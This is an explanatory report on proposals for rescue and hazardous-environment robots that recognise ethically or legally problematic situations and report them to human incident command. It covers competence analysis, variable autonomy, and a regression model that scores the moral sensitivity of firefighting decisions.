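# How robots could recognise ethically or legally problematic situations during a mission and report them to people

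## What is being proposed, and for which machines?

The proposal is that robots working away from people, in places such as burning buildings, contaminated ground or the seabed, should recognise ethically or legally problematic situations and report them to a person. Such a robot would check throughout its mission, the bounded task that a person has given it, whether lives, rights or laws are at stake in a way that calls for a human decision. In the proposal's own example, a rescue robot enters a danger zone and finds several people who need help, but it cannot carry them all, so someone has to decide who goes to safety first. The robot should recognise that this requires a moral trade-off and immediately inform incident command, the people in charge of the rescue operation, rather than make the choice itself. Incident command then decides what the robot does next, using recognised criteria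 that exist before the mission starts, such as recommendations for disaster relief.

The example comes from *Kompetent im Einsatz*, a German white paper of January 2021 on missions in space, in the deep sea and in disaster areas. Jürgen Beyerer, a professor of computer science in Karlsruhe, wrote it with four co-authors from robotics, medical informatics and space research. All five belonged to a working group of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of about 200 experts that Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research set up in 2017. The working group, which considered only civilian missions, also had members from Dortmund's institute for fire and rescue technology and from a company that responds to nuclear accidents.

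The group had already described the rescue problem in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Retten, schützen, erkunden* (May 2019), in which a robot can care for only one person although several need help. This is a dilemma, a situation in which every available option breaches a requirement or sacrifices something of serious value. The group listed how robots should act in dilemmas as an open question and called for a formal framework covering technology, law and ethics together. The 2021 answer is narrower and easier to build towards, because the robot has to recognise when a decision is needed but people still make it.

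### The machines and their missions

The proposal concerns self-learning systems, which do tasks using models learned from data, without a person programming every step, and may keep learning while in use. Such systems don't always act independently; a smart prosthesis learns, for example, but its wearer controls it. Beyerer and co-authors deal with systems that have some independence and whose hardware can withstand what they call hostile-to-life environments. In the mildest of these, harm increases with the length of the stay, as with radiation or extreme noise. People can enter others, such as space or deep water, only with special equipment. In the worst, such as a building close to collapse, the risk to anyone who enters is unacceptable.

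Two scenarios from the 2019 report show how much the missions differ. In one, an underwater robot receives its orders from a control centre, travels to an offshore wind turbine and inspects its foundations. It works alone from launch because communication through water is poor or absent. In the other, a chemical plant has exploded and is on fire. Drones map the site and measure pollutants in the air, while ground robots scout routes for the rescuers and monitor the condition of casualties. The robots report their findings to incident command, and some work in close physical contact with victims. Plattform Lernende Systeme expected both scenarios to become feasible in roughly four to six years, or around 2023 to 2025.

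A robot on the seabed needs broad abilities and considerable independence. A rescue robot can do with less, since people are close by and may want help with only a few well-defined parts of the job. Conditions can also change during a mission. Beyerer and co-authors describe a scouting robot that crosses open, level ground with little help, then reaches an area of collapsed buildings, where it is less competent and needs more help. Developers of factory systems and driverless cars usually fix one level of autonomy at the design stage, or two or three levels with a switch between them. The group argues that this is too rigid for hostile environments and proposes variable autonomy, in which the robot's share of decisions changes during the mission, in small steps if necessary.

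In *Competent in use*, the official English summary, Beyerer gives the guiding rule as "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary". This is partly for safety, because nobody has to enter the danger zone for a task that a robot can do alone. It is also because there are few operators, the people who supervise robots and can take control of them, while several robots might search a large unstable building at the same time. If each robot alerts an operator only when it meets a problem that it cannot or should not solve itself, one operator can look after more robots.

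For this rule, Beyerer and co-authors assume that the ethical and legal limits are already clear and are included in what counts as "possible" and "necessary". The rule therefore does not help to find those limits, and a robot that applies it still needs another way to recognise when it has reached a point where it may not go on alone.

In the proposed arrangement, a human has the final say. The paper calls this person's role the superior instance. Whoever holds it defines the mission, can intervene at any time, has the ethical competence that the robot lacks, and bears responsibility. In principle, a more capable machine could fill the role, or a hierarchy of machines could pass harder questions upwards. The paper rejects both options for now, arguing that no machine is competent enough and that no ethical or legal framework exists for using one in this way.

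In debates about autonomous weapons and vehicles, this sort of arrangement is usually called meaningful human control, which means that people can knowingly influence a machine's behaviour and answer for it. The white paper doesn't use the term, but its requirements come close to it. A person with formal authority over the choice between casualties does not have this kind of control if they learn of the choice only after the robot has driven off with one of them. This is why the proposal emphasises recognising the problem early and keeping the person informed.

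### Four components

Beyerer and co-authors call four components indispensable for the responsible use of such robots:

- a running analysis of whether the robot is competent enough for its current task;
- a running analysis of whether it is getting into an ethically problematic situation or would have to make ethically problematic decisions;
- a running analysis of whether it is getting into a situation that raises legal questions;
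- a component that secures the human's situational awareness, so that a person can take control at short notice.

In this report, "detection component" refers to the ethical and legal analysis together. As the paper briefly describes them, the ethical triggers are a growing danger to human life, personal rights or the environment, and the legal triggers are questions of personal rights, property, responsibility, insurance and liability.

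According to the white paper, the robot should do the analysis itself even when a person is supervising it. If people had to judge continuously whether the robot was still up to its task, the job would take their constant attention and cancel the gain in staffing. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in hazardous environments*, an undated interview about the white paper, Beyerer adds that even an experienced operator cannot always recognise in time that an autonomous system needs help, because the situations are usually complex. This is even harder with a learning system, since the operator can hardly tell how learning has changed what the robot can do.

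People may still step in on their own initiative, for instance because they foresee an ethical or legal problem that the robot has not reported (a miss). How well this safeguard works depends on how closely they are watching, and the proposal aims to let them watch less. An operator who has six robots and has learned to wait for their reports is less likely to notice two casualties in a camera image than an operator with one robot. Beyerer and co-authors assume that in fields such as disaster response, people will have to observe the robots constantly for some time to come. As long as that holds, the conflict is less severe, but operators also don't get much of the promised relief.

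Situational awareness is a person's up-to-date grasp of what is happening around the robot and what may happen next. The component responsible for it should always have the necessary information ready in a suitable form, so that an operator can quickly understand the situation on site. Situational awareness matters for every handover, when the robot transfers a decision or control to a person. For example, an operator who is told that two people need rescue also needs to know how far apart they are and how fast the fire is moving. All of this depends on the communication link. If the link is too slow or has too little bandwidth for useful intervention, the authors would rather let the robot keep more autonomy, even if the human is more competent.

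### How the robot would judge its own competence

Competence analysis is the robot's running estimate of whether it is able and permitted to do the current task alone. Ability and permission are different matters, and a robot may have either without the other. Beyerer and co-authors name six inputs:

- the task and its difficulty;
- the robot's skills;
- its present state;
- the options for action open to it;
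- constraints such as rules, limits and prohibitions;
- the potential for ethical conflict.

The calculation starts by comparing the difficulty of the task with the robot's skills. If they match, the robot still has to consider its state and its options. A robot that is good at exploring unknown terrain may still get stuck and have no real options left, and then somebody must steer it by remote control. Finally, the robot has to check whether its guidelines allow it to do the task at all. One proposal is for the robot to continuously compute its expected success at solving the problem alone, derive its need for human support from this, and request that support when necessary. Optionally, the robot could also compare itself with the operator and pass the task to whichever of them is better at it. This comparison could draw on a scheme from the 1950s that lists what people do better (drawing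 conclusions, perceiving) and what machines do better (reacting quickly, calculating).

The result determines how much autonomy the robot has. The scale of autonomy, adapted from research on human-robot interaction, has nine modes, from complete remote control through several forms of shared control to full autonomy. Lower competence always means more human intervention. The robot proposes a suitable mode and the person selects it.

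The design has a gap in how it handles ethical conflict. In the diagram that leads from inputs to modes, competence is a weighted function of the skills needed, the skills present, the available options and the current restrictions, and no single factor settles the result. Ethical conflict has no entry of its own in this diagram, although it is listed elsewhere as one of the six inputs. Weighting makes sense for technical difficulties, because a robot with poor sight may compensate with a good map. Technical strengths cannot compensate for a moral conflict, yet a strong robot with a clear route and a full battery would score high even while facing a choice between two lives. Beyerer and co-authors write that the whole decision passes to the operator in ethically relevant situations, which requires a signal that overrides the score. The separate ethical analysis could supply such a signal,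 but they do not discuss how its output and the competence score would combine.

### One task through seven stages

A robot can need human help at any point between receiving an order and completing it. Beyerer and co-authors divide this process into seven stages and name the problem that may occur at each. The right-hand column below applies their stages to an invented order to search one floor of a burning chemical plant and bring out anyone there.

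| Stage | Problem that calls for help | In the search of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receiving the task | The robot cannot make sense of the task | The order refers to "the old laboratory", and the robot's map has no such room |
| 2. Analysing the task | The task is impermissible, or the robot cannot do it | The floor lies in a zone that incident command has closed |
| 3. Planning | The robot cannot or may not plan the execution | No plan covers the whole floor before the battery runs out |
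| 4. Checking the plan | The plan contains impossible or impermissible steps | The route leads through a door that the robot may not force |
| 5. Checking the preconditions for each action | The robot cannot interpret the situation, or cannot or may not begin | Smoke hides whether a shape on the floor is a person |
| 6. Acting | The robot could not or was not permitted to carry out the action | The casualty lies under a beam that the robot cannot lift |
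| 7. Checking the results | The robot cannot assess the results, or they differ from the plan | At the exit the robot cannot tell whether the casualty is breathing |

For some tasks, the robot would also have to check at the start whether the order comes from an authorised person. It may ask the operator questions while deciding whether the task is permissible.

To notice these problems, the robot mostly needs to make comparisons. It compares the order with patterns of action it knows, the skills required with the skills it has, each step with criteria for what is permissible, and the state it has reached with the state it planned. Engineers can specify comparisons like these if someone has written down the criteria. For example, a robot with a list of closed zones can check whether a zone is on it.

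The rescue example differs because the problem lies in the relation between the options. Suppose the robot finds two casualties and can carry only one at a time. Taking either one first is possible and permissible, and each action passes the checks at stages 4, 5 and 6. A plan with two trips may even satisfy stage 3, since on paper it gets both people out. The situation is still a dilemma because whoever waits may die, and none of the seven stages compares the options in this respect. The robot might report a shortage of transport capacity, but incident command would then receive a logistical message when it needed a moral one. The stages are well suited to finding prohibited or failing actions, but a detection component also has to compare the permissible ones.

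Even when a robot recognises a problem, people must be able to understand its report. A machine's internal model of a scene can differ greatly from a human's, so Beyerer and co-authors propose "interpreter" modules that translate human commands for the robot and the robot's requests for the human. These modules should be able to learn, and they do not have to be part of the robot itself.

### What the proposal leaves open

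In January 2021, the authors wrote that most of the additional components were beyond the state of research and technology. Existing robots performed well in certain scenarios but had no built-in way of monitoring their own competence for a given task. Even the people who deployed them relied on experience and had few standard criteria for assessing that competence objectively. The authors say only that recognising ethical trade-offs automatically is a challenge and needs thorough research. They name no algorithm, no sensor data from which a robot could infer a moral conflict, and no acceptable rate of misses or false alarms.

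Beyerer and co-authors set different research milestones for ethics and law. In the English summary, they want engineers to work out how a robot can notice an ethical problem and tell people about it, but for the law, the robot need only recognise "legally problematic occurrences". In the main text, a robot that detects an ethical trade-off must inform incident command immediately. For legal problems, they require a component for automatic recognition only where such problems are to be expected, and they don't say who should be told. The difference is more likely loose drafting than a deliberate distinction, because the summary elsewhere calls for components that recognise and communicate both kinds of situation. As written, though, a robot could meet the legal milestone by registering a possible breach of privacy and telling nobody, so no human decision would follow.

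In the rescue example the robot reports to incident command, but in the general description the operator decides what to do. In a large operation these may be different people. Beyerer and co-authors also do not define a fallback state, meaning what the robot does while it waits for an answer or when none comes. The closest they come is a remark that certification before the robot goes into service could examine procedures for safely breaking off a mission, along with insurance and liability. This omission is serious in the rescue example, because both casualties lose time while the robot stops and waits.

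The same platform returned to learning robots in March 2025 with *KI in der Robotik*, by Beyerer, Kirchner and co-authors. The paper uses variable autonomy and competence analysis from the 2021 work to describe how a robot could earn more autonomy step by step. At first a person steers the robot remotely or demonstrates a skill. Later the robot proposes actions for approval, then acts under correction, and finally turns to people only when it meets a problem or is uncertain. If a difficulty is too great, it goes back to a form of learning that demands more human effort. The robot must therefore be able to tell when a task exceeds its competence, and the paper refers to the 2021 analysis for that ability.

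The component that recognises ethical or legal problems does not reappear, and none of the seven use cases is a rescue mission. They range from waste sorting and tree pruning to care and recovering old munitions from the sea. The nearest equivalent to the component is a safeguard that Beyerer and Kirchner recommend for robots that learn. People write policies that both humans and machines can read. During operation, a part of the robot that is independent of its AI checks each intended action against these policies and then allows or blocks it. The working group had already proposed such enforcement in 2019, then as a protection against misuse.

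A check of this kind is closer to existing technology than a detector of moral conflict, and it could stop a robot from forcing a door or entering a closed zone. But it may block an action without telling anyone why, and it covers only the rules that someone has written. If a robot found two casualties and had room for only one, the check would find no violation in carrying either and would allow whichever action the robot proposed.

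## When is a situation ethically or legally problematic?

Before engineers can build a detection component, someone has to define what it should detect. Beyerer and co-authors propose that a situation is ethically problematic when danger is growing to human life or to any other legally protected interest, such as privacy.

A robot that applied this criterion literally would report too much and still miss important cases. In a burning building the danger to life keeps rising, so the robot would send alerts almost constantly, mostly about things the firefighters already know. But it would send no alert about two casualties in a room where the danger is high but steady, even though it cannot take both. The criterion also doesn't specify whether the danger has to come from the robot or may come from its surroundings. In the rescue example, the fire threatens both people, and the robot only reaches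 one of them later.

It makes more sense for the robot to look for choices than for rising danger. On this view, the robot should report a situation when its next action, or its waiting, would breach a norm (a rule of law, ethics or custom) or put one protected interest ahead of another, unless someone with the authority to decide has already settled the matter. The level of danger then determines how urgent the report is.

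### Five kinds of trouble

Five kinds of trouble can look much the same to a robot's sensors, but people have to respond to each of them differently.

| Kind | What it is | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | Something in the surroundings that can injure people or cause damage, such as leaking gas | Removing it or keeping away |
| Breach of a norm | An action that a rule forbids, or the omission of one that it requires | A different plan, or an exception from someone entitled to grant it |
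| Dilemma | Every available option breaches a requirement or sacrifices something of serious value | A choice, or a new option such as a second robot |
| Uncertainty about the facts | The robot doesn't know something on which the right action depends | Better information |
| Disagreement about values | People who accept the same facts rank the interests at stake differently | A decision by someone with authority, or a procedure that everyone accepts |

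Hazards, disagreements about values and dilemmas can each occur without the others. A heat-resistant robot that crosses an empty, burning corridor faces a hazard but no moral question. If one firefighter thinks it is obviously right to film casualties and another thinks it is obviously wrong, they disagree about values, but neither faces a dilemma.

Real situations usually mix several kinds of problem. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) retells a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers below don't know whether there are civilians inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, enter it or withdraw. A sensor might show whether anyone is inside, which is a question of fact. It can't settle how much risk the soldiers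 should accept to spare civilians who may be there, because that is a question of value.

If a robot mistakes a gap in its information for a dilemma, incident command may struggle with a question that a second look would have answered. Mistaking a dilemma for a gap in information is worse in a fire, because the robot keeps scanning while both casualties wait.

### Four cases

The first case is the rescue example, with one stretcher and two injured people. The fire is a hazard but does not create the dilemma, since the robot would face the same fire with only one casualty. Carrying either person out breaches no norm. There is a dilemma if both are unconscious, because whoever waits may die, but not if one has a broken wrist and can walk out behind the robot. In thick smoke the robot may be unable to tell how badly they are injured. It should probably report the situation anyway, since any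 time it spends finding out reduces both people's chances. Even with complete information, some people would first take the casualty in greatest danger and others the one most likely to survive. If incident command has adopted criteria beforehand, the robot should follow them, although they do not reduce the danger to the person left behind.

Suppose the robot's camera films an injured person whose clothes have burned away. This raises a privacy problem, even though the robot is following its operator's orders and the filming puts nobody's life in more danger. Hoque, Riya and Sun (2024), in *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response*, note that rescue robots can record and share private data from victims' most sensitive moments, and that fear of the legal consequences of a data breach deters organisations from using them. Whether the filming breaches a norm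 depends on the applicable law and on what happens to the images. A doctor may need them to assess the burns, so switching the camera off could harm the injured person. This is rarely a true dilemma, because the robot can often show the images only to the doctor and store nothing. But it has to recognise the problem before it sends the images to a screen that the whole control room can see.

In a third case, a robot reaches the locked door of a private flat that may have a victim inside. Few people would object to forcing the door if someone were certainly lying behind it, and there would be no reason to force it if the flat were certainly empty. Because the robot cannot tell which is true, it should first make quick checks, such as calling out and listening for a reply. If doubt remains, someone has to decide how likely it must be that a person is inside before a robot may break into a home.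 That value judgement is needed only because the facts are uncertain. A useful report would therefore include the evidence for a victim as well as the fact that the door is locked.

In the last case, an order conflicts with a safety rule. An operator tells the robot to cross a closed zone to reach a casualty on the other side. This is the easiest of the four cases to detect, since the robot only has to compare the order with the rule, but interpreting the conflict is harder. If the gas that led to the closure has cleared, the order breaches a norm but there is no longer a hazard. If the gas is still there and no other route exists, the breach is part of a dilemma, because the casualty may die if the robot refuses and the gas may explode if it obeys. A message that the order is impermissible would not distinguish between these situations, and would leave out the possible consequences of refusing.

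The reason for the order matters too. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, distinguishes three explanations for an operator's apparent failure: overload or lack of competence, a culpable violation, and reasonable disagreement with the norm itself. An overloaded operator may have forgotten that the zone is closed and needs only a reminder. An operator who thinks the rule is wrong for this fire needs a decision from incident command. The robot can hardly tell these cases apart, but it can ask whether the operator knows about the closure.

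### Noticing before judging

Psychologists call the ability to notice moral problems moral sensitivity. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews research on this ability, which largely builds on the work of the psychologist James Rest. Rest divided moral action into four components: noticing a moral problem, judging what is right, being motivated to do it, and having the character to carry it through. He defined the first, moral sensitivity, as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the responses available.

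Someone can know the facts of a situation without recognising that it is problematic. Jordan's opening example is a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who voted against recalling the Pinto despite having detailed photographs of a burnt-out one in which several people had died. The coordinator later described a "muting of emotion" in the job, as concern for people's lives faded. Similarly, a robot's camera can record both casualties while its software treats them as two objects to transport.

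Noticing a problem logically comes before judging it, but the two don't always happen in that order. According to Rest and colleagues, the components influence each other in both directions, so a judgment may draw attention to something that nobody had noticed. A robot therefore has to keep looking for problems after it has sent a report. For instance, when incident command decides to take one casualty first, that decision raises the question of whether to leave a camera and a loudspeaker with the other.

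Researchers define moral sensitivity in three ways. Some require only that a person recognises a moral issue, while others also require that the person treats it as important. Rest included feeling, because he believed no moral thought was entirely free of it. A machine could plausibly meet the first definition, and perhaps the second if engineers gave it a way to rank issues. Under Rest's definition, a robot that correctly reports every relevant situation might still have no moral sensitivity, but this doesn't matter to incident command as long as the reports are correct.

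People are a fairly low standard against which to judge a robot's ability to recognise ethical problems. In one study in Jordan's review, viewers answered open questions about a television news story on a hit-and-run accident. On average they raised 3.63 of the 11 ethical issues in the researchers' coding scheme and 1.74 of the 6 affected parties, although they mentioned about half of the story's general features. They may have noticed more than they mentioned, and trained rescuers would probably do better in their own field, just as advanced dental students outscored beginners on a test about dentistry. Still, the result casts doubt on the claim by Beyerer and co-authors that, for a concrete situation, people can usually give clear answers to questions such as how independently a robot may ethically and legally act. The people who list problems for a robot or label its training data are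 likely to overlook some problems themselves.

In robotics, "moral sensitivity" has come to describe situations rather than people. It means the degree to which a decision in a situation affects people's welfare, rights or values. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy, safety or equality, either immediately or through a chain of later decisions. In their view, people should make all such decisions, and machines may do tasks that are not morally sensitive, such as moving around.

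This division is hard to maintain in a rescue. If one casualty lies at each end of a corridor, the robot decides who gets help first by turning left or right. Driving is morally neutral in an empty building but highly sensitive here, so engineers cannot label whole types of task as safe to delegate. Almost everything a rescue robot does affects someone's safety, so a detector that only answered yes or no would report almost every movement to the operator. The detector needs to distinguish slight effects from serious ones, for instance with a numerical score.

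### Setting the limits in advance

Engineers of automated vehicles already define the conditions, such as road type and weather, under which a vehicle may drive itself. Outside these conditions, called the operational design domain, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose adding a moral part to this domain, so that it covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. Their example is a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought to be used for nails.

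Their proposal builds on tracking, a condition for human control described in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). An autonomous system meets this condition if it can respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A robot that keeps to its planned route past an injured person fails the condition if the people who sent it would want it to stop.

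To define a moral domain, designers first model the things and relationships that the system will encounter. For a rescue robot, these would include casualties, residents, firefighters, doors and closed zones. Designers then use past cases, interviews and workshops with the people affected to find out which moral reasons matter in that setting. Finally, they build in limits. Existing examples of technical limits include geofencing, which keeps a drone out of a defined area, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits.

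Designers can define a robot's domain by listing the situations in which it may act alone, rather than those in which it may not. This helps with detecting problems because a situation that nobody foresaw falls outside the domain, so the robot should report it. However, the robot must be able to tell that it has left the domain. Heavy rain looks different from dry weather on camera, but a casualty who is refusing help may look much like one who is waving for it.

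Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce. They expect the boundaries of the domain to stay blurred, because some morally relevant features cannot be quantified and people disagree about moral questions. They conclude that people, not the machine, should decide whether the system may go beyond the domain, and that checking whether it is still inside takes deliberation in context. This fits the idea of a robot that reports to people, but it gives the robot no precise boundary to test against. Engineers could make it report when it comes near the boundary, but this would cause more false alarms. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the proposal in interdisciplinary discussions and illustrate it with scenarios about an automated car and AI-based hiring, so there are no results yet on how well a robot could keep to such a domain.

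### Does noticing already take moral understanding?

Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, doubts that any list can do the work of moral sensitivity. The argument draws on John McDowell, Martha Nussbaum, David Wiggins and Stuart Hampshire, who were inspired by Aristotle. For them, seeing which features of a situation matter morally is a practical skill, closer to playing jazz than to following instructions, and nobody can write it down completely. A system that follows rules needs some of the form

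F₁, …, Fₙ → A

in which certain features of a situation, F₁ to Fₙ, lead to an action A. The list is finite, so each feature has to be of a type that can recur. But some things that matter morally are unique, such as the history that two friends share, and a list of types leaves them out.

Graff's example is a care robot whose elderly patient refuses to take a medicine. A rule might tell the robot to alert the family if refusal raises the risk of a fatal illness. Whether it should depends, among other things, on how capable the patient is of deciding and whether the family is overbearing. The designers could add a condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but then they would need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, their visits and many other signs. People could instead identify the relevant features for the robot, but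 Graff argues that they would then have done a crucial part of the moral work.

This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to make moral decisions. The designers of a reporting robot can accept the point, because they intend people to make the moral judgements, both when writing the list and when answering the report. A smoke alarm is useful without understanding why fire is bad, and a robot could likewise count the casualties, compare that number with the number of stretchers it has, and call for help. The approach also suits rescue better than care, because rescuers mostly deal with strangers and are supposed to treat them all by the same public criteria. Unique personal relationships therefore matter less. Graff concedes that moral machines may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where this kind of sensitivity plays a smaller role.

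The reply is weaker when nobody has listed the sign of a problem. Hoque and colleagues report that many people see the handling of dead bodies by robots as disrespectful. If a robot's list covers only living casualties, it may push a body aside like any other obstacle and send no alert, because no life is in danger. Designers can add bodies to the list afterwards, but Graff says such repairs correct one specific failing without making the system more sensitive in general. A person who makes the same mistake can learn a more general lesson from a colleague's reproach.

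Some signs on the list take judgment to recognise. An image classifier could learn to detect "undressed", but recognising "refuses help" requires distinguishing a considered refusal from panic or confusion. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar problem with weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch, but a vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat has some freedom to interpret the order. A rescue robot with orders to report every refusal of help is more like the vessel, because it decides what counts as a refusal.

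Reporting can also be a moral act. Graff's care robot must decide whether to tell someone, and the patient may have good reason to want it to keep quiet. Van Diggelen and colleagues count delegating a decision to someone else as a possible moral decision. In a rescue, the case for reporting is usually much stronger because someone could die if the robot stays silent, but an alert about the undressed casualty could still add to the harm if it included the picture.

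Operators who have learned to wait for reports may miss what the robot leaves out, and the display can make this more likely. Longo argues that the display shapes what operators can notice and care about, because designers have already chosen its icons, alert thresholds and categories. Heat signatures and movement are easy to show, while distress and ambiguity tend to be reduced to a single score. If a casualty is pushing the robot away, the operator may see only a warm, moving shape.

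## Can a robot score how much is morally at stake?

A detection component could use a numerical score to separate serious effects on people from slight ones. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) built a model that produces such a score in a firefighting simulation. Their robot predicts the moral sensitivity of a decision on a scale from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the robot hands the decision to its operator. Otherwise it decides alone. The operator can overrule either allocation.

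*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024), by the same three authors, had described a simpler arrangement in which people make moral decisions and robots make non-moral ones. A score allows for degrees of moral importance. It also avoids a weakness of Beyerer and co-authors' competence calculation, because it leaves out the robot's skills and battery, which could offset a moral concern.

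### Four decisions and four equations

Verhagen and colleagues based the simulation on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its firefighting robot. They modelled four decisions: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to containing the fire, whether to extinguish the fire or evacuate people first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

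For each decision, expert firefighters named the four features of the situation they considered most important. The researchers then wrote a survey with two versions of each decision, with different values for these features. 54 participants rated how morally sensitive each version was and described changes that would have made their rating much higher or lower. They also said how comfortable they would feel if the robot made the decision.

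This produced 1,153 data points. For each decision, the researchers fitted a linear regression, which weights the features so that their sum best matches the ratings. All four lists had included how long the fire had been burning, but this had no statistically significant effect, so the researchers dropped it, leaving three features per decision.

| Decision | Predicted moral sensitivity |
|---|---|
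| Continue the search or contain the fire | M = 0.37 + 3.74Vᵤ + 4.63Vₒ + 4.65Vₘ + 0.002R + 0.39L |
| Extinguish first or evacuate first | M = 2.20 + 0.31N − 0.41Sₙ − 2.22Sₛ + 1.73L |
| Send firefighters in to find the source | M = 3.58 + 2.27Vᵤ + 3.76Vₒ + 3.26Vₘ − 0.020R − 0.61Tₕ − 1.48Tₗ |
| Send firefighters in to rescue a victim | M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D |

R is the estimated number of minutes until the building collapses, and N is the number of victims. All other terms are switches that equal 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not:

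- Vᵤ, Vₒ and Vₘ stand for an unknown number of people in the building, one person, and more than one. All three are 0 if nobody is inside.
- L is 1 if the source of the fire is still unknown.
- Sₙ and Sₛ stand for smoke that spreads at normal speed or slowly. Both are 0 if it spreads fast.
- Tₕ and Tₗ stand for a temperature above or below the safety threshold, which the survey defined as the point at which substances in the building ignite by themselves. Both are 0 if the temperature is close to it.
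- T, in the last equation, is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above.
- D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if the distance is large.

In the first equation, the score depends almost entirely on whether anyone is inside the building. If the building is empty, the score barely exceeds 1, even with 150 minutes left and the source unknown. With one person inside, it is at least 5.0, and further people add only 0.02. The participants evidently thought it mattered a great deal whether anyone's life was at risk, but that the number of people at risk hardly mattered.

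The second equation gives its highest scores when the usual guideline no longer works. According to the survey text, firefighters normally extinguish the fire first, but may have to evacuate first if smoke spreads fast and they have not found the source. With one victim, the score is 4.24 under those conditions and 0.29 if the smoke spreads slowly and the source is known. The third equation similarly gives a higher score when the temperature is close to the safety threshold than when it is clearly above or below it.

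Participants may have rated borderline cases as more sensitive because no rule settles them. The score would then measure how open a decision is as well as how much is at stake. That would be useful for a reporting robot, which has less reason to call someone about a decision that firefighting rules already settle. But a low score wouldn't always mean that little is at stake. If the heat is far too great for anyone to enter, the decision is clear, but the victim is in at least as much danger as in a borderline case.

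### Working through a rescue decision

Suppose the robot finds a critically injured person far from the source of the fire, and the temperature is above the safety threshold. T and D are both 0. If the building will probably stand for another 40 minutes, the last equation gives

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47

Verhagen and colleagues compared two robots, one with a threshold of 3.5 and the other with a threshold of 5.0. The first would hand this decision to its operator, while the second would decide for itself whether firefighters should go in. Setting M equal to each threshold shows when the robots change their behaviour:

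(6.47 − 3.5) / 0.050 = 59.4 minutes

(6.47 − 5.0) / 0.050 = 29.4 minutes

The more cautious robot hands the decision to a person once less than about 59 minutes remain, and the more independent one does so only when less than about 29 remain. Between those two points, the threshold alone determines whether a person or the robot decides if firefighters risk their lives.

The other combinations of temperature and distance give these handover points:

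| Temperature | Victim and fire source | Handover at threshold 3.5 | Handover at threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above safety threshold | Far apart | Below about 59 minutes | Below about 29 minutes |
| Above safety threshold | Close together | Below about 50 minutes | Below about 20 minutes |
| Below safety threshold | Far apart | Below about 21 minutes | Never |
| Below safety threshold | Close together | Below about 12 minutes | Never |

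At a handover threshold of 5.0, the robot never hands over this decision if the temperature is below the safety threshold, because the score reaches only 4.51 even one minute before the expected collapse. As in Beyerer and co-authors' competence score, a favourable factor can offset a bad one. Moderate heat does not make a falling roof less dangerous to firefighters, so engineers would have to add a separate rule for imminent collapse.

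The weight of R is also poorly supported. Both versions of the survey's rescue question set the time to collapse at 30 minutes, so the effect of time probably comes from the altered situations that participants described. A straight line fitted to such answers becomes unreliable far from 30 minutes. With T and D at 0, the equation gives scores outside the scale that participants used, above 6 when less than 9 minutes remain and below 0 when more than 129 minutes remain. The simulation's countdown starts in the higher of these ranges, at 150 minutes.

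### Choosing the threshold

The two thresholds lie on either side of a reference value of 4.2, which was derived from participants' comfort with machine decisions. Participants rated their comfort from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable), and a second regression showed that it fell as moral sensitivity rose, turning negative at 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues considered this the appropriate point for a handover. They chose 3.5 and 5.0 because these values were roughly equally far from 4.2 and easy to grasp. In the rescue example, a threshold of 4.2 would lead to a handover below about 45 minutes.

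The authors acknowledge that the value is subjective and that no ground truth exists for when a person should decide. Comfort is a reasonable place to start, since firefighters are unlikely to use a robot whose independence disturbs them. But 4.2 is a neutral point in the overall trend, so some participants were presumably uncomfortable at lower scores. People can also be comfortable with a machine's decision because they overestimate its abilities. And survey participants have less to lose than a firefighter the robot sends in or a victim it leaves behind.

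Any threshold also trades misses against false alarms. A low one interrupts the operator for decisions that the robot could have made acceptably, which takes attention from other robots. With a high one, the robot makes more decisions that a person should have made. In an experiment with 72 people, the robot with the lower threshold gave them 70.62% of the decisions, and the robot with the higher threshold gave them 18.58%. Statistics can predict how many alerts a threshold will cause, but someone still has to judge how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to avoid one miss. This is a moral choice, and incident command is better placed to make it than the engineers who fit the equations.

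The four decisions also do not need to share one threshold. Sending people into a building exposes them to danger they would otherwise avoid, whereas deciding whether to extinguish or evacuate first mainly concerns the robot's own work. A fire brigade could leave the first kind of decision to people whatever the score, and use the equations only for the second.

### From the simulation to a real fire

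In the simulation, the robot never has to work out which decision it faces. The program raises the question of tactics four times, at intervals of 20 simulated minutes, and the question about the source of the fire once, after 30 minutes. The other two come up when the robot finds a mildly injured victim in a burning office or a critically injured victim anywhere. An equation produces a score only after a question has come up. The programmers have therefore done much of what a detection component is supposed to do, which is to notice that there is something to decide.

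This limits what the model could do in the rescue example from the German white paper. None of the four equations covers which of two casualties the robot should carry out first. The equation for rescues comes closest, but it has no term for the number of victims, so it gives the same score for two as for one. The score also wouldn't change if a casualty refused help or appeared undressed on camera, because the model's features describe only the fire, the building and the number and location of victims. Researchers could collect ratings for more decisions in the same way, but situations that nobody has listed would still have no equation.

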